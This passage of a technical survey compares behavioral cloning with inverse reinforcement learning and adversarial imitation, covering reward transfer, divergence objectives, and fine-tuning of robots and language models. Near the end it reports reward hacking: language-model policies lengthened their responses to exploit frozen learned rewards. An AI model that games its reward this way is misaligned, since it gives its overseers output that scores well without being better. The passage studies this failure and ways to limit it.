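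The experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten training environments and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. The table shows the largest loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100. In one set of tests, the training environments were all about equally different, and in the other, some were much more alike than others.

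| What the method learned from the demonstrations | Equally different environments | Unequally different environments |
|---|---|---|
| A reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| A cloned policy, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL's discriminator, from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| One robust policy, from several environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| A reward, from each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
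| A reward, from environments the method chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

The reward learned from a single environment transferred worse than the cloned policy, even though the agent could retrain on it in each test environment. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that rewards transfer better than policies. However, the rewards could depend on actions, so these tests lacked AIRL's state-only restriction, which is meant to help rewards transfer. When the environments were equally different, most of the improvement came from varied demonstrations, since the robust policy also did well. When they differed unequally, the learned reward had a clear advantage only if the method chose its environments. The problems were small, and the expert was soft-optimal with a known amount of randomness. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

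On random mazes, the version that chose its environments from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When every goal is out of reach, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that none of the cells it can reach is better than another.

### Errors in the learned reward

Even after a researcher has resolved the ambiguity, a reward estimated from limited data contains errors, and training in the new environment can compound them. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a simulator of sepsis treatment in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They resolved the ambiguity by assuming in advance what the reward is for giving no treatment in each state. The new environment differed in its dynamics, its discount factor and the amount of randomness in the policy.

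The usual approach learns the reward first and then treats it as correct. Hao and colleagues instead solved for the reward and the new values together, which keeps one kind of error in the reward from passing directly into the values. With 2,500 episodes from the original environment and 25,000 from the new one, the mean squared error of the estimated state values fell from 83.38 to 6.739. The treatment decisions barely improved, however, with regret (how far the resulting policy fell short of the best one) going from 0.171 to 0.168.

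### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these results assume a model of how the expert's behavior follows from its reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) argues that such a model of people will practically always be wrong to some degree, because building a complete one would require answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Skalse adds that this matters less for imitation, where a reward only has to help produce the right behavior, than for finding out what a person really wants. To be reused in a new environment, a reward must also do more than reproduce the old behavior.

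In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes in the model are harmless, assuming unlimited data and no restriction on the reward. Their weaker standard for harmlessness requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one in the original environment, while the stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

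| Model of the expert | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong level of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong level of randomness |

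The Boltzmann model is therefore the most robust. The demonstrator whose hand slips 10% of the time doesn't fit the model, but if the slips include both running and stepping left, it would still recover a reward that makes walking right optimal. That reward could be inaccurate about how bad each alternative is.

None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the dynamics or the discount factor. A researcher who wrongly believed that "walk right" moved the agent left would see the expert choose it at every step and conclude that the expert wanted to be in cell 1. Mistakes about the discount factor are a more common problem, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily and can't easily check which one the expert used. The same mathematics shows that an unrestricted reward learned from demonstrations in one environment isn't guaranteed to transfer to arbitrary new dynamics or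 discount factors, even when the model of the expert is right. Transfer to a new starting state is safe if the expert's behavior covered every state.

These negative results use a strict standard, under which a reward counts as wrong if its optimal policies differ at all from those of the true reward. Skalse and Abate expect small mistakes about the dynamics or discount factor to lead to similar policies, though they don't prove it. They also note that the negative results may not hold for a restricted class of rewards. For example, if only one transition can have a nonzero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Assuming the reward is linear in known features, Villin and colleagues prove that their transfer guarantees still hold when the expert is suboptimal, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal.

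## Do the four families optimize the same objective?

Behavioral cloning, IRL, GAIL and learning from observation optimize largely different objectives, though a learner that copies the expert exactly is optimal under all of them. Most learners copy the expert imperfectly, and the objectives differ in which errors they penalize most.

### One formula, several divergences

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write each method as the minimization of a divergence, a measure of how far the learner's distribution is from the expert's. Most of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

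KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are equal, and otherwise its value generally depends on which comes first. The forward KL, with the expert's distribution first, is large if the learner rarely does something the expert does often. The reverse KL, with the learner's distribution first, is infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never does.

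Behavioral cloning minimizes the forward KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's action distributions, averaged over the expert's states. AIRL minimizes the reverse KL between their state-action occupancies, and GAIL minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between those occupancies. Ghasemipour and colleagues added FAIRL, a version of AIRL meant to minimize the forward KL between occupancies. GAIfO, by Torabi and colleagues, minimizes the same divergence as GAIL, but between distributions of state transitions.

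The table shows these for two imperfect learners in the corridor. Each acts as the expert does except for the error named at the top of its column.

| Method | What it minimizes | Runs half the time | Steps left 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Forward KL between actions, on the expert's states | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| FAIRL | Forward KL between state-action occupancies | 0.693 | 0.135 |
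| AIRL | Reverse KL between state-action occupancies | Infinite | Infinite |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon divergence between state-action occupancies | 0.43 | 0.087 |
| GAIfO | Jensen-Shannon divergence between transition occupancies | 0 | 0.087 |
| True return lost, for comparison | | 1.0 | 1.07 |

(The Jensen-Shannon figures follow Ho and Ermon, who leave out the usual factor of one half.)

The two learners lose almost the same return, but cloning's loss is nearly seven times higher for the runner than for the other learner, and GAIL's is five times higher. GAIfO's loss is zero for the runner. The reverse KL is infinite for both learners, because both take actions the expert never takes.

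The choice of divergence matters most when no policy the learner can represent matches the expert. Suppose the expert steers left of an obstacle half the time and right of it the other half, but the learner can only produce a single bell-shaped distribution of steering angles. Minimizing the forward KL gives a wide distribution centered on the obstacle, while minimizing the reverse KL gives one concentrated on one side. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) says that researchers often prefer the reverse KL because the forward KL can lead to dangerous behavior like steering into the obstacle. The paper agrees that AIRL minimizes the reverse KL, but notes that AIRL's reward differs subtly from the one given by the adversarial derivation.

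### Does cloning ignore where the learner goes?

Ghasemipour and colleagues say that cloning matches only the expert's actions, while AIRL and GAIL also match the states the expert visits. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), which independently attempts the same unification, derives cloning from the forward KL between whole episodes, including their states. The expert and the learner face the same dynamics, so the transition probabilities cancel and only the difference in actions remains.

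Both descriptions are correct. The forward KL between occupancies splits into two parts:

KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ) = KL(d_E ‖ d) + cloning's KL

Here d_E and d are the expert's and the learner's distributions over states alone. For the learner that steps left, the parts are 0.030 and 0.105. Cloning minimizes only the second part directly, but the second part also limits the first. To see this, stop each episode with probability 1 − γ after every step. The last state-action pair then has distribution ρ, and looking at only that pair can't make two distributions easier to tell apart than looking at the whole episode. The KL between the shortened episodes is cloning's KL times 1/(1 − γ), so

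KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ) ≤ cloning's KL / (1 − γ)

For this learner the bound is 1.05, well above the true value of 0.135. A perfect clone also visits the right states, so whether cloning "matches states" depends on how the phrase is defined. The more substantive question is how fast an imperfect clone drifts from those states. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same kind of horizon penalty as in the T²ε bound.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether adversarial methods beat cloning because they match the expert's occupancies or because they use a different direction of the KL. FAIRL matches occupancies but uses the same KL direction as cloning, so it should do as badly as cloning if direction were the reason. With four demonstrations of HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. On Hopper, the scores were 1,435, 3,393 and 3,379, respectively. The researchers concluded that matching the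 expert's states accounts for most of the gain.

However, FAIRL may not be a clean test. Its reward is −h eʰ, where h = ln D − ln(1 − D). The expected value of this reward is minus the forward KL, up to a constant factor, but the reward changes with the policy, and a reinforcement learning step treats it as fixed. For the corridor learner that runs half the time, the reward is −1.39 for walking and about 0 for running, so a small step would make the learner run more. A reward that followed the gradient of the forward KL would be eʰ, which is 2 for walking and 0 for running. FAIRL works on these robots, but it isn't clear that it does so by minimizing the forward KL.

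DAgger provides better evidence for the same conclusion. It uses the same loss as cloning, with the KL in the same direction, but on states the learner reaches. With 32 demonstrations of HalfCheetah, it scored 8,418, compared with 8,347 for AIRL and 872 for cloning. Cloning scored so low partly because the experimenters kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration.

### Matching rewards or matching action values

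Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, start from the imitation gap instead of a divergence. Let Q_π(s, a) be the return from taking action a and then following the learner, and Q_E(s, a) the return from taking a and then following the expert. The gap has three equivalent forms:

- the expert's total reward minus the learner's
- the sum, over the states the expert visits, of how much better the expert's action is than the learner's, measured by Q_π
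- the sum, over the states the learner visits, of how much better the expert's action is than the learner's, measured by Q_E

The stuck learner, which steps left in cell 1 and right everywhere else, shows how the three forms differ. Over 100 undiscounted steps it earns 97 less than the expert. In the first form, it misses a reward of 1 on 97 steps. In the second, it makes a single mistake, in cell 1 at the first step, which loses all 97. In the third, it makes a mistake at every step, and 97 of those mistakes each delay the expert's arrival by a step and lower the return by 1.

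The learner knows neither the reward nor the action values. It therefore guards against the worst function f in some class, by making its own average of f close to the expert's. Averages of this kind are called moments. If the worst mismatch per step, on a normalized scale, is ε, the gap is at most of the following order:

| What the method matches | Whose states | What it needs | Examples | Bound on the gap |
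|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Each agent's own | Interaction | GAIL, maximum-entropy IRL | εT |
| The learner's action values | The expert's | Demonstrations only | Behavioral cloning | εT² |
| The expert's action values | The learner's | Interaction and an expert to query | DAgger | εuT |

Here u is the recoverability parameter, taken over every action-value function in the class. Learning from observation doesn't appear because these forms use the expert's actions.

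ε means something different in each row of the table, so the table doesn't prove that GAIL makes smaller errors than cloning. Suppose the first step is beside a cliff, and a learner falls off with probability p and otherwise behaves perfectly. On the expert's states it errs only at the first step, so its average mismatch is about p/T, and the second bound gives (p/T) × T² = pT. A method that matches rewards also compares behavior at the bottom of the cliff, where a learner that falls spends the rest of the episode. Its mismatch is therefore about p, and the first bound also gives pT. Xu and colleagues' 2019 analysis has a gap of order 1/(1 − γ)² for cloning and 1/(1 − γ) for GAIL, and they also note that the errors in their comparison are measured differently.

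The bounds show which information each method uses. Matching rewards measures the consequences of a mistake directly, so a small ε guarantees more, but it is also harder to reach. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a task that branches at every step and never rejoins. With three actions and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes, and a learner that matches rewards may have to search among them. A learner that matches action values on given states has only three choices at each of the ten steps. Swamy and colleagues also prove that if mistakes cannot be undone, a fixed rate of wrong actions can cause a performance gap of order T², even when an expert answers queries.

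In one of their experiments, getting expert advice in the states the learner reaches isn't enough. The expert flies a drone through a forest, dodging trees sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. DAgger collects the expert's advice in those states but fits the average action, so the drone flies straight into the first tree. A version that checked only whether the drone swerved, in either direction, got through the forest.

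### How a policy implies a reward

IRL turns a reward into a policy by reinforcement learning. For soft-optimal policies, the calculation also runs backwards. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, rearrange the softened Bellman equation to get

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Any function Q therefore defines both a policy, exp(Q − V), and a reward that makes this policy soft-optimal. IQ-Learn trains one network for Q and needs no separate reward network or discriminator.

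Its objective is the expert's average reward, minus the best soft return on that reward, minus a penalty on large rewards. As in maximum causal entropy IRL, the values cancel along the expert's path, and the first two terms reduce to

E_E[Q(s, a) − V(s)] = E_E[log π(a | s)]

Kang points out that this is exactly cloning's log loss with the sign reversed. Because Q can be any function, the policy is as free as a clone. The penalty is all that separates the two methods, and it is also the only term in which the next state matters:

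(1/4α) E_E[(Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')])²]

Garg and colleagues prove that the same problem is equivalent to occupancy matching with an entropy bonus, using the χ² divergence instead of Jensen-Shannon. The formula is therefore both a penalized form of cloning and a variant of GAIL, which is the strongest evidence that the families are related.

The penalty can greatly affect performance in practice. With one Humanoid demonstration and interaction with the environment, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 and GAIL scored 233, compared with 5,313 for the expert.

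The learned reward is less certain than the policy. Adding any function c(s) to Q leaves the policy unchanged and adds c(s) − γE[c(s')] to the reward, which is reward shaping. Kang shows that the first two terms of the objective don't change either, so the penalty alone determines which shaped version is learned, and the data don't guarantee that this version is the true reward. On Hopper, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, but Garg and colleagues list their rewards' dependence on the dynamics as a limitation.

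Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, clone first and then read a reward off the clone. They use reinforcement learning with a penalty of α times the KL between the policy and a prior policy p, usually a uniform one. The derivation has three steps:

1. The best policy under this penalty is π(a | s) = p(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α).
2. Taking logarithms gives α log(π(a | s) / p(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s).
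3. Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')], the right-hand side is r(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

This is the reward r shaped by the potential V. So if the clone is the best policy for some reward, α log(π/p) is a shaped version of that reward. Watson and colleagues call α log(π/p) the coherent reward. It is a shaped version of the *true* reward only if the expert was soft-optimal and the clone is accurate.

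Suppose α = 1 and, in every cell of the corridor, a clone walks right with probability 0.9, runs with probability 0.05 and steps left with probability 0.05. The uniform prior gives each action probability 1/3, so the coherent reward is ln 2.7 ≈ 0.99 for walking right and ln 0.15 ≈ −1.90 for each of the other two. In a state unlike any in the demonstrations, the clone should match the prior, which makes the reward 0 for every action. An ordinary network may instead give a wrong action high probability there, so the method needs a special architecture.

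Training on this reward with the same prior and the same α would leave the clone unchanged. In the familiar cells, the clone's average reward is 0.70 per step and its penalty for differing from the prior is also 0.70, so every state is worth 0. The method improves on the clone because it changes the penalty. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) use the method to fine-tune large robot policies in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. They explain that the second stage penalizes departures from the clone, with a separate strength.

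This gives the agent a reason to return to states the expert visited. If we add the extra cell to the left of the start, where the expert never went, the clone acts at random there. Under the new penalty, the agent earns nothing in that cell and 0.70 per step in the others, so with reinforcement learning it learns to move right. It learns this from the environment, since the demonstrations don't cover the extra cell.

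### Disputes about words and differences in results

Some disagreements in this literature are mostly about labels. Ghasemipour and colleagues call GAIL an IRL method, while Kang calls it an imitation algorithm that doesn't recover a reward. Both accept the same formula for the discriminator but differ on whether IRL has to end with a usable reward. SQIL, which gives a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's state-action pairs and 0 for the learner's own, is even harder to classify. Barde and colleagues describe it as a regularized version of cloning. Swamy and colleagues describe it as a reward-matching method whose discriminator never updates, and draw the practical conclusion that it loses the usual guarantee and has to stop training early.

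Other differences, such as whether the data include actions, change what the learner can achieve. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) proves that matching transitions is equivalent to matching state-action pairs when the dynamics are injective. The corridor's dynamics aren't injective, because walking and running lead to the same cell. GAIfO's divergence of 0 for the runner would also be 0 under the forward or reverse KL, and no other choice of divergence can replace the missing actions.

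GAIL also differs from cloning because it has to sample the learner's own behavior by interacting with the environment. Kang describes ValueDICE, which tries to match occupancies from fixed data alone, and cites a 2022 study by Li and colleagues that traced ValueDICE's entire advantage over a strong cloning baseline to architecture and regularization. Much of GAIL's advantage over cloning seems to come from interaction, and little from its objective.

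None of the methods that match distributions determines how the learner should act in states the expert never visits. With a single agent, this does not harm a perfect imitator, because it never reaches those states. But in a game, an opponent can deliberately steer play into them. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that a learner that matches the experts perfectly can then lose an amount proportional to the horizon.

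Some imitators aim only for the expert's return and don't try to match its distribution. If two actions are equally good, a learner can earn that return without copying how often the expert chose each. Viano and colleagues take this approach with OVI, an algorithm that builds on the third form of the imitation gap. If the learner can't query the expert, an important class of such methods can fail even with unlimited demonstrations.

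The families also produce different outputs. A clone and its coherent reward contain the same information about the expert, and the reward is useful for further training in the same environment. But the reward doesn't describe the expert's goal, because it still favors the expert's old actions after their effects change. AIRL's state-only reward can avoid this problem, but only by assuming that the expert's reward depends on the state alone, which rewriting a policy as a reward does not assume.

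## When does learning a reward beat copying actions?

In 2016, GAIL beat cloning by a wide margin on most simulated robots, partly because the experimenters had discarded most of each demonstration. The choice between cloning and learning a reward looks different now that cloned policies are often large pretrained models. In much of the recent work, researchers clone first and then test whether training on a learned reward improves the policy.

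The cloned policy and the learned reward come from the same demonstrations, so learning a reward adds no new examples of good behavior. Any improvement over cloning must come mainly from the learner's own practice or from knowledge that researchers build into the reward.

### Improving a robot policy after cloning

Scherer and colleagues started with pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They fine-tuned it with behavioral cloning on 200 demonstrations per task, froze it, and trained a much smaller policy alongside it. The robot carries out the average of the two policies' actions. The smaller policy is also first trained by cloning, and the coherent reward is calculated from its action probabilities.

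Most reinforcement learning of this kind relies on a critic, a network that estimates how good each action is. A new critic is inaccurate, and a policy trained on its estimates can quickly lose what it learned from cloning. The coherent reward avoids this common problem by making the clone optimal at the start, so a critic pretrained on that reward starts with estimates consistent with the clone's actions.

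The researchers ran each method five times on six simulated tasks, with 500,000 steps of practice. The table shows the average success rate over the whole of practice, calculated from their figures. "Sparse reward" means −1 per step until the robot succeeds. ResFit, the strongest rival method, uses a sparse reward to learn corrections to the clone.

| Task | Frozen clone | Learned reward | Sparse reward, same starting policy | ResFit |
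|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 94% | 64% | 87% |
| Coffee | 78% | 95% | 38% | 97% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 79% | 18% | 85% |
| Threading | 14% | 79% | 3% | 2% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 99% | 29% | 99% |

The learned reward raised success on Threading to 92% by the end of training. It was the only method whose success rate never fell below the clone's at the start of practice, though it made little progress on Nut Assembly, a long task. ResFit did slightly better on two tasks, and its results on Threading varied widely between runs.

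The comparison with the sparse reward overstates what the learned reward contributes, because the sparse-reward learner also lacked the penalty for departing from the clone. The learned reward also wasn't the only information about the task, since the episode ended when the environment reported success. The learner therefore still needed a way to detect success.

A real robot arm had to push a cube along a track and over a finish line without letting it slide off the side. The policy became nearly perfect within 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of practice. When pi-0.5 was instead trained on another 50,000 steps of human demonstrations, it succeeded only about half the time. Practice therefore produced a better policy than the same amount of extra demonstration, at least on this one task, with 25 trials per evaluation.

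### Why the reward needs pretraining too

Starting GAIL from a cloned policy helps very little, as Orsini and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues prove a bound that helps to explain this. Let r be the true reward, r₁ the reward at the start of training, and π₁ the starting policy. After K rounds of alternating updates, the bound on the imitation gap includes the term

(1/K) × [(return of π_E − return of π₁, under r) − (return of π_E − return of π₁, under r₁)]

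This term is the reward error. Another term measures how far the starting policy's action probabilities are from the expert's. Cloning reduces that term but leaves r₁ random, so the reward error can stay large.

The corridor learner that steps left 10% of the time has a true gap of 1.07. If r₁ is zero everywhere, the expert and the learner score the same, so the bracket is 1.07. If r₁ is 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, the learner scores 0.21 higher than the expert, so the bracket grows to 1.28. Early training on such a reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

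The bracket contains only differences between two policies' returns. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so the bracket is zero for a shaped version of the true reward, as it is for the true reward itself. The ambiguity that prevents inverse reinforcement learning from identifying the true reward is therefore harmless here. For a soft-optimal expert, log π_E(a | s) is one of these shaped rewards, and a clone provides an estimate of it without further training. Compounding errors matter less here because the reward scores one action at a time and the clone doesn't have to act through a whole episode.

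With N demonstrations, this pretraining reduces the reward error to at most about

C|S||A|T² / (KN)

where C is the largest ratio, over all states and time steps, of how often the clone is in a state to how often the expert is. If the expert never varies and the clone ever leaves its path, C is infinite and the bound is useless. The assumption that the expert is soft-optimal rules this out, because such an expert sometimes tries every action, but C can still be very large. The proof also covers only problems small enough to treat each state separately.

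The experiments used eight simulated control tasks with three runs each, and the experts were trained programs. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining, and it was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining both the policy and the reward was faster and more stable, and it was at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods on every task.

### Knowing the reward without knowing the dynamics

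A reward is of little use to a learner that doesn't know what its actions do. Viano and colleagues prove this for two-step tasks in which the learner already has the true reward. The number of rounds it needs can grow in proportion to the number of states, even though it can act in the environment and ask the expert what to do in each round. The reward identifies the good states, but the learner must still find out which action leads to one from each starting point.

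They compare what a learner can achieve if its networks can represent the reward, the expert's value function or the expert's policy:

| What the learner can represent | With fixed demonstrations | With queries to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | Not enough | Not enough |
| The expert's value function | Not enough | Enough |
| The expert's policy | Enough | Enough |

"Enough" means the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, not with the number of states. The value function is more useful than the reward because it already includes the effects of the dynamics. In the corridor, it assigns 7.29 to walking right from cell 1 and 6.56 to stepping left, so a learner with these values could choose well without knowing where either action leads.

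In these results, interaction means asking the expert about states the learner has reached. GAIL and the robot fine-tuning methods let the learner practice without asking the expert, so the results don't show how much practice alone helps. Copying can be good enough, since cloning and DAgger did well in Viano and colleagues' tests when the learner's network was as large as the expert's.

### Language as a problem with known dynamics

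A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a Markov decision process:

| Part of the decision process | Language equivalent |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Dynamics | Adding the token to the text |
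| Policy | The language model |
| Demonstration | A prompt with an expert's response |

If the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the action is "Paris", the next state is always "The capital of France is Paris". Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts with good responses by minimizing −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the response. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is the sum of the log losses on each token given the text before it. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore behavioral cloning, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

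Errors can still compound, because a wrong token stays in the text and can lead the model into states unlike its training data. Foster and colleagues' log-loss analysis suggests that long responses need not make this compounding worse. But Zeng and colleagues point out that the analysis assumes training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which isn't possible in general for neural networks.

A learned reward may transfer better than a policy when the dynamics change, for example when a robot's motors or surroundings change. This argument is weaker for language models, because their dynamics are known and adding a token always has the same effect. A learned reward can still be useful for new prompts or for training another model.

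Practice, however, takes far fewer resources, because the model needs only computing time to write responses and score them, not a robot or simulator. The model also avoids the difficulty of Viano and colleagues' two-step tasks, in which the learner didn't know where its actions led. They cite a result by Joshi and colleagues that if a whole response counts as one action, being able to represent the reward is enough, even with fixed demonstrations.

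Finding a response with a high reward can still be hard. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses. Viano and colleagues show that using a value function to guide the choice of each token can make this search exponentially faster if the learner can query the expert.

### What a learned reward adds to fine-tuning

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether learning a reward helps even without practice. They used a version of IQ-Learn that adds a penalty on large rewards, with an adjustable weight, to the cloning loss. In text, the next state is the demonstration so far plus one more token, so the objective can be computed from fixed data.

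They fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, on tasks such as summarization and grade-school mathematics. Learning a reward slightly improved task scores and made responses more varied. GAIL was less convenient because, to remain stable, it had to start from a fine-tuned model and keep the fine-tuning loss. The study was an early sign that the approach could work at scale, but its models are far smaller than today's leading ones.

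In PARED, a more recent method, the policy also learns from its own responses. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) introduced it in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, although their demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not people. GPT-5.1 answered 4,000 prompts, half for adults and half for children. PARED describes each response by eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and length. For each audience, a simple classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's responses using these features, their squares and their products. The policy then trains on the reward ln D, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, and PARED keeps refitting the classifier to recent responses.

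The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained version's responses with the original model's on 800 new prompts. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded a pair if the two verdicts differed.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% |
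| Learned reward alone | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then the learned reward | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |

Direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own saved responses, without a separate reward. PARED has a clear lead over fine-tuning alone, but not over direct preference optimization, because their confidence intervals overlap. In the last row, maximizing the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made the fine-tuned model worse, so those scores alone don't explain PARED's result.

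That last comparison came out differently when Gemma 3-4B was the policy. Fine-tuning followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, while fine-tuning followed by the simple average won 75.9%. The reward also depends on more than the demonstrations, because the helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from a model much larger than the policy.

The choice of features can matter more than the starting policy. The learned reward alone reached 72.1% when the features included length, but 84.6% when the researchers removed it, above the 79.0% for fine-tuning. The policy therefore may not need fine-tuning first.

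It's also unclear whether PARED improved the fine-tuned model by making it a better imitator. In those runs, the policy's win rate rose, but the distribution of its features moved further from that of the demonstrations. Some of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for a certain style or length. The confidence intervals also don't include variation between training runs.

Unlike a cloned policy, PARED's reward can be used to choose among finished responses. Wiliński and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, write 16 responses to each prompt, and selected the one with the highest reward. The selected response beat a random alternative in 58.2% of decided comparisons. This result is modest given how well the classifier told demonstrations from the model's responses, perhaps because the 16 candidates were very similar.

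### When the demonstrations leave out the reasoning

Many datasets contain a question and a good answer but not the reasoning that produced it. Cloning can train a model to give the answer directly. To train a model that reasons first, it would have to maximize

π(answer | question) = Σ_z π(z, answer | question)

where z is a line of reasoning. There are far too many possible lines of reasoning to add up. The problem resembles learning from observation, where the demonstrations also leave out the actions that led to a visible result.

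Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, replace the sum with a learned reward for the answer, so the model can try any reasoning and learn from the reward its answer receives. They show that adjusting the reward to favor expert answers over the policy's own maximizes the same likelihood, if the policy is optimal for each successive reward. This reward update has the same form as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

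RARO uses one language model as both policy and critic. The critic is given an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer, and a partial reward for a tie. An earlier version, which gave the critic one answer at a time, was unstable. Once the policy is as good as the expert, that kind of critic can't tell their answers apart, so the rewards become random. Direct comparison and the tie option reduce this noise.

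The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on demonstrations with reasoning added by the model, and three rounds of direct preference optimization. RARO beat the best method that didn't use a verifier (a program that checks answers) by 13.7 percentage points on a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, and by 8.2 points on harder mathematics. On the puzzle, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with a verifier. In poetry writing, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the best baseline's, with GPT-5 as the judge. Poetry was the only one of these tasks with no verifier, so the evidence for the method's intended use depends on GPT-5's ratings alone.

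A verifier and a learned reward can also be used together. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) introduced VARL, which Wiliński and colleagues describe as combining a verifier's reward with a continually updated discriminator. The verifier rewards correct results, while the discriminator preserves other qualities of the demonstrations and makes it harder for the policy to exploit flaws in the verifier.

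### Exploiting errors in the learned reward

The main objection to a learned reward is that reinforcement learning will exploit its errors. The reward may be accurate for the responses used to fit it but badly wrong for unusual ones the policy finds later. Cloning also makes mistakes, but it doesn't search for behavior that scores well.

PARED is an unusually clear example because its reward is readable. It fitted the classifier once, froze it, and used it as the reward to train the fine-tuned Qwen model. The coefficients on length and squared length were positive for both audiences, so the classifier rated longer responses as more expert-like, other things being equal. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. For adults, the two length terms alone imply that this growth multiplied the odds of "expert" by about ten. By the end, the classifier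 usually scored the policy's responses above the real demonstrations, but the win rate against the original model was only 58.1%.

Ye and colleagues (2025) report much the same failure in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where they train a student model on a teacher's text. With a frozen discriminator, the student began exploiting the reward after about 300 training steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

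The usual remedy is to keep refitting the reward. Once the policy's responses are longer than the demonstrations, a newly fitted classifier treats extra length as a sign of the policy, so the reward starts to penalize it. With refitting, PARED's responses stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. Ye and colleagues' student stayed stable for thousands of steps when its discriminator trained alongside it.

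Refitting helps most when the reward has a serious error that the policy can exploit. When PARED started from the original model without fine-tuning, refitting raised the win rate only from 67.0% to 72.1%. When the length feature was removed, the win rate after fine-tuning was 83.7% with the frozen reward and 84.6% with the refitted one. A researcher who can see which feature the policy is exploiting may be able to remove it instead of refitting the reward.

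A refitted reward also depends on which of the policy's responses the classifier is trained on. If these are all recent and overlong, the classifier may stop penalizing very short responses. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies this dependence and adds lasting comparisons to stabilize the reward. RARO, for the same reason, trains its critic partly on a store of all past answers, and PARED gives its initial data as much weight as the recent responses.

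Scherer and colleagues keep the coherent reward fixed instead of refitting it. The reward is close to zero in unfamiliar states, so the policy gains little by entering them. They didn't compare the fixed reward with a refitted one, so it isn't clear which works better on robots.

Neither remedy can correct an error that the reward's inputs don't reveal. The discriminator of Zhu and Wang, for example, sees only the robot's joint positions. In one test, the robot put an object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. Their best policy succeeded at some point in 76.6% of episodes, but only 58.6% ended in success. (A policy trained on the teacher's own scores had a similar drop, so the discriminator may not be the cause.)

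### Which conditions favor a learned reward?

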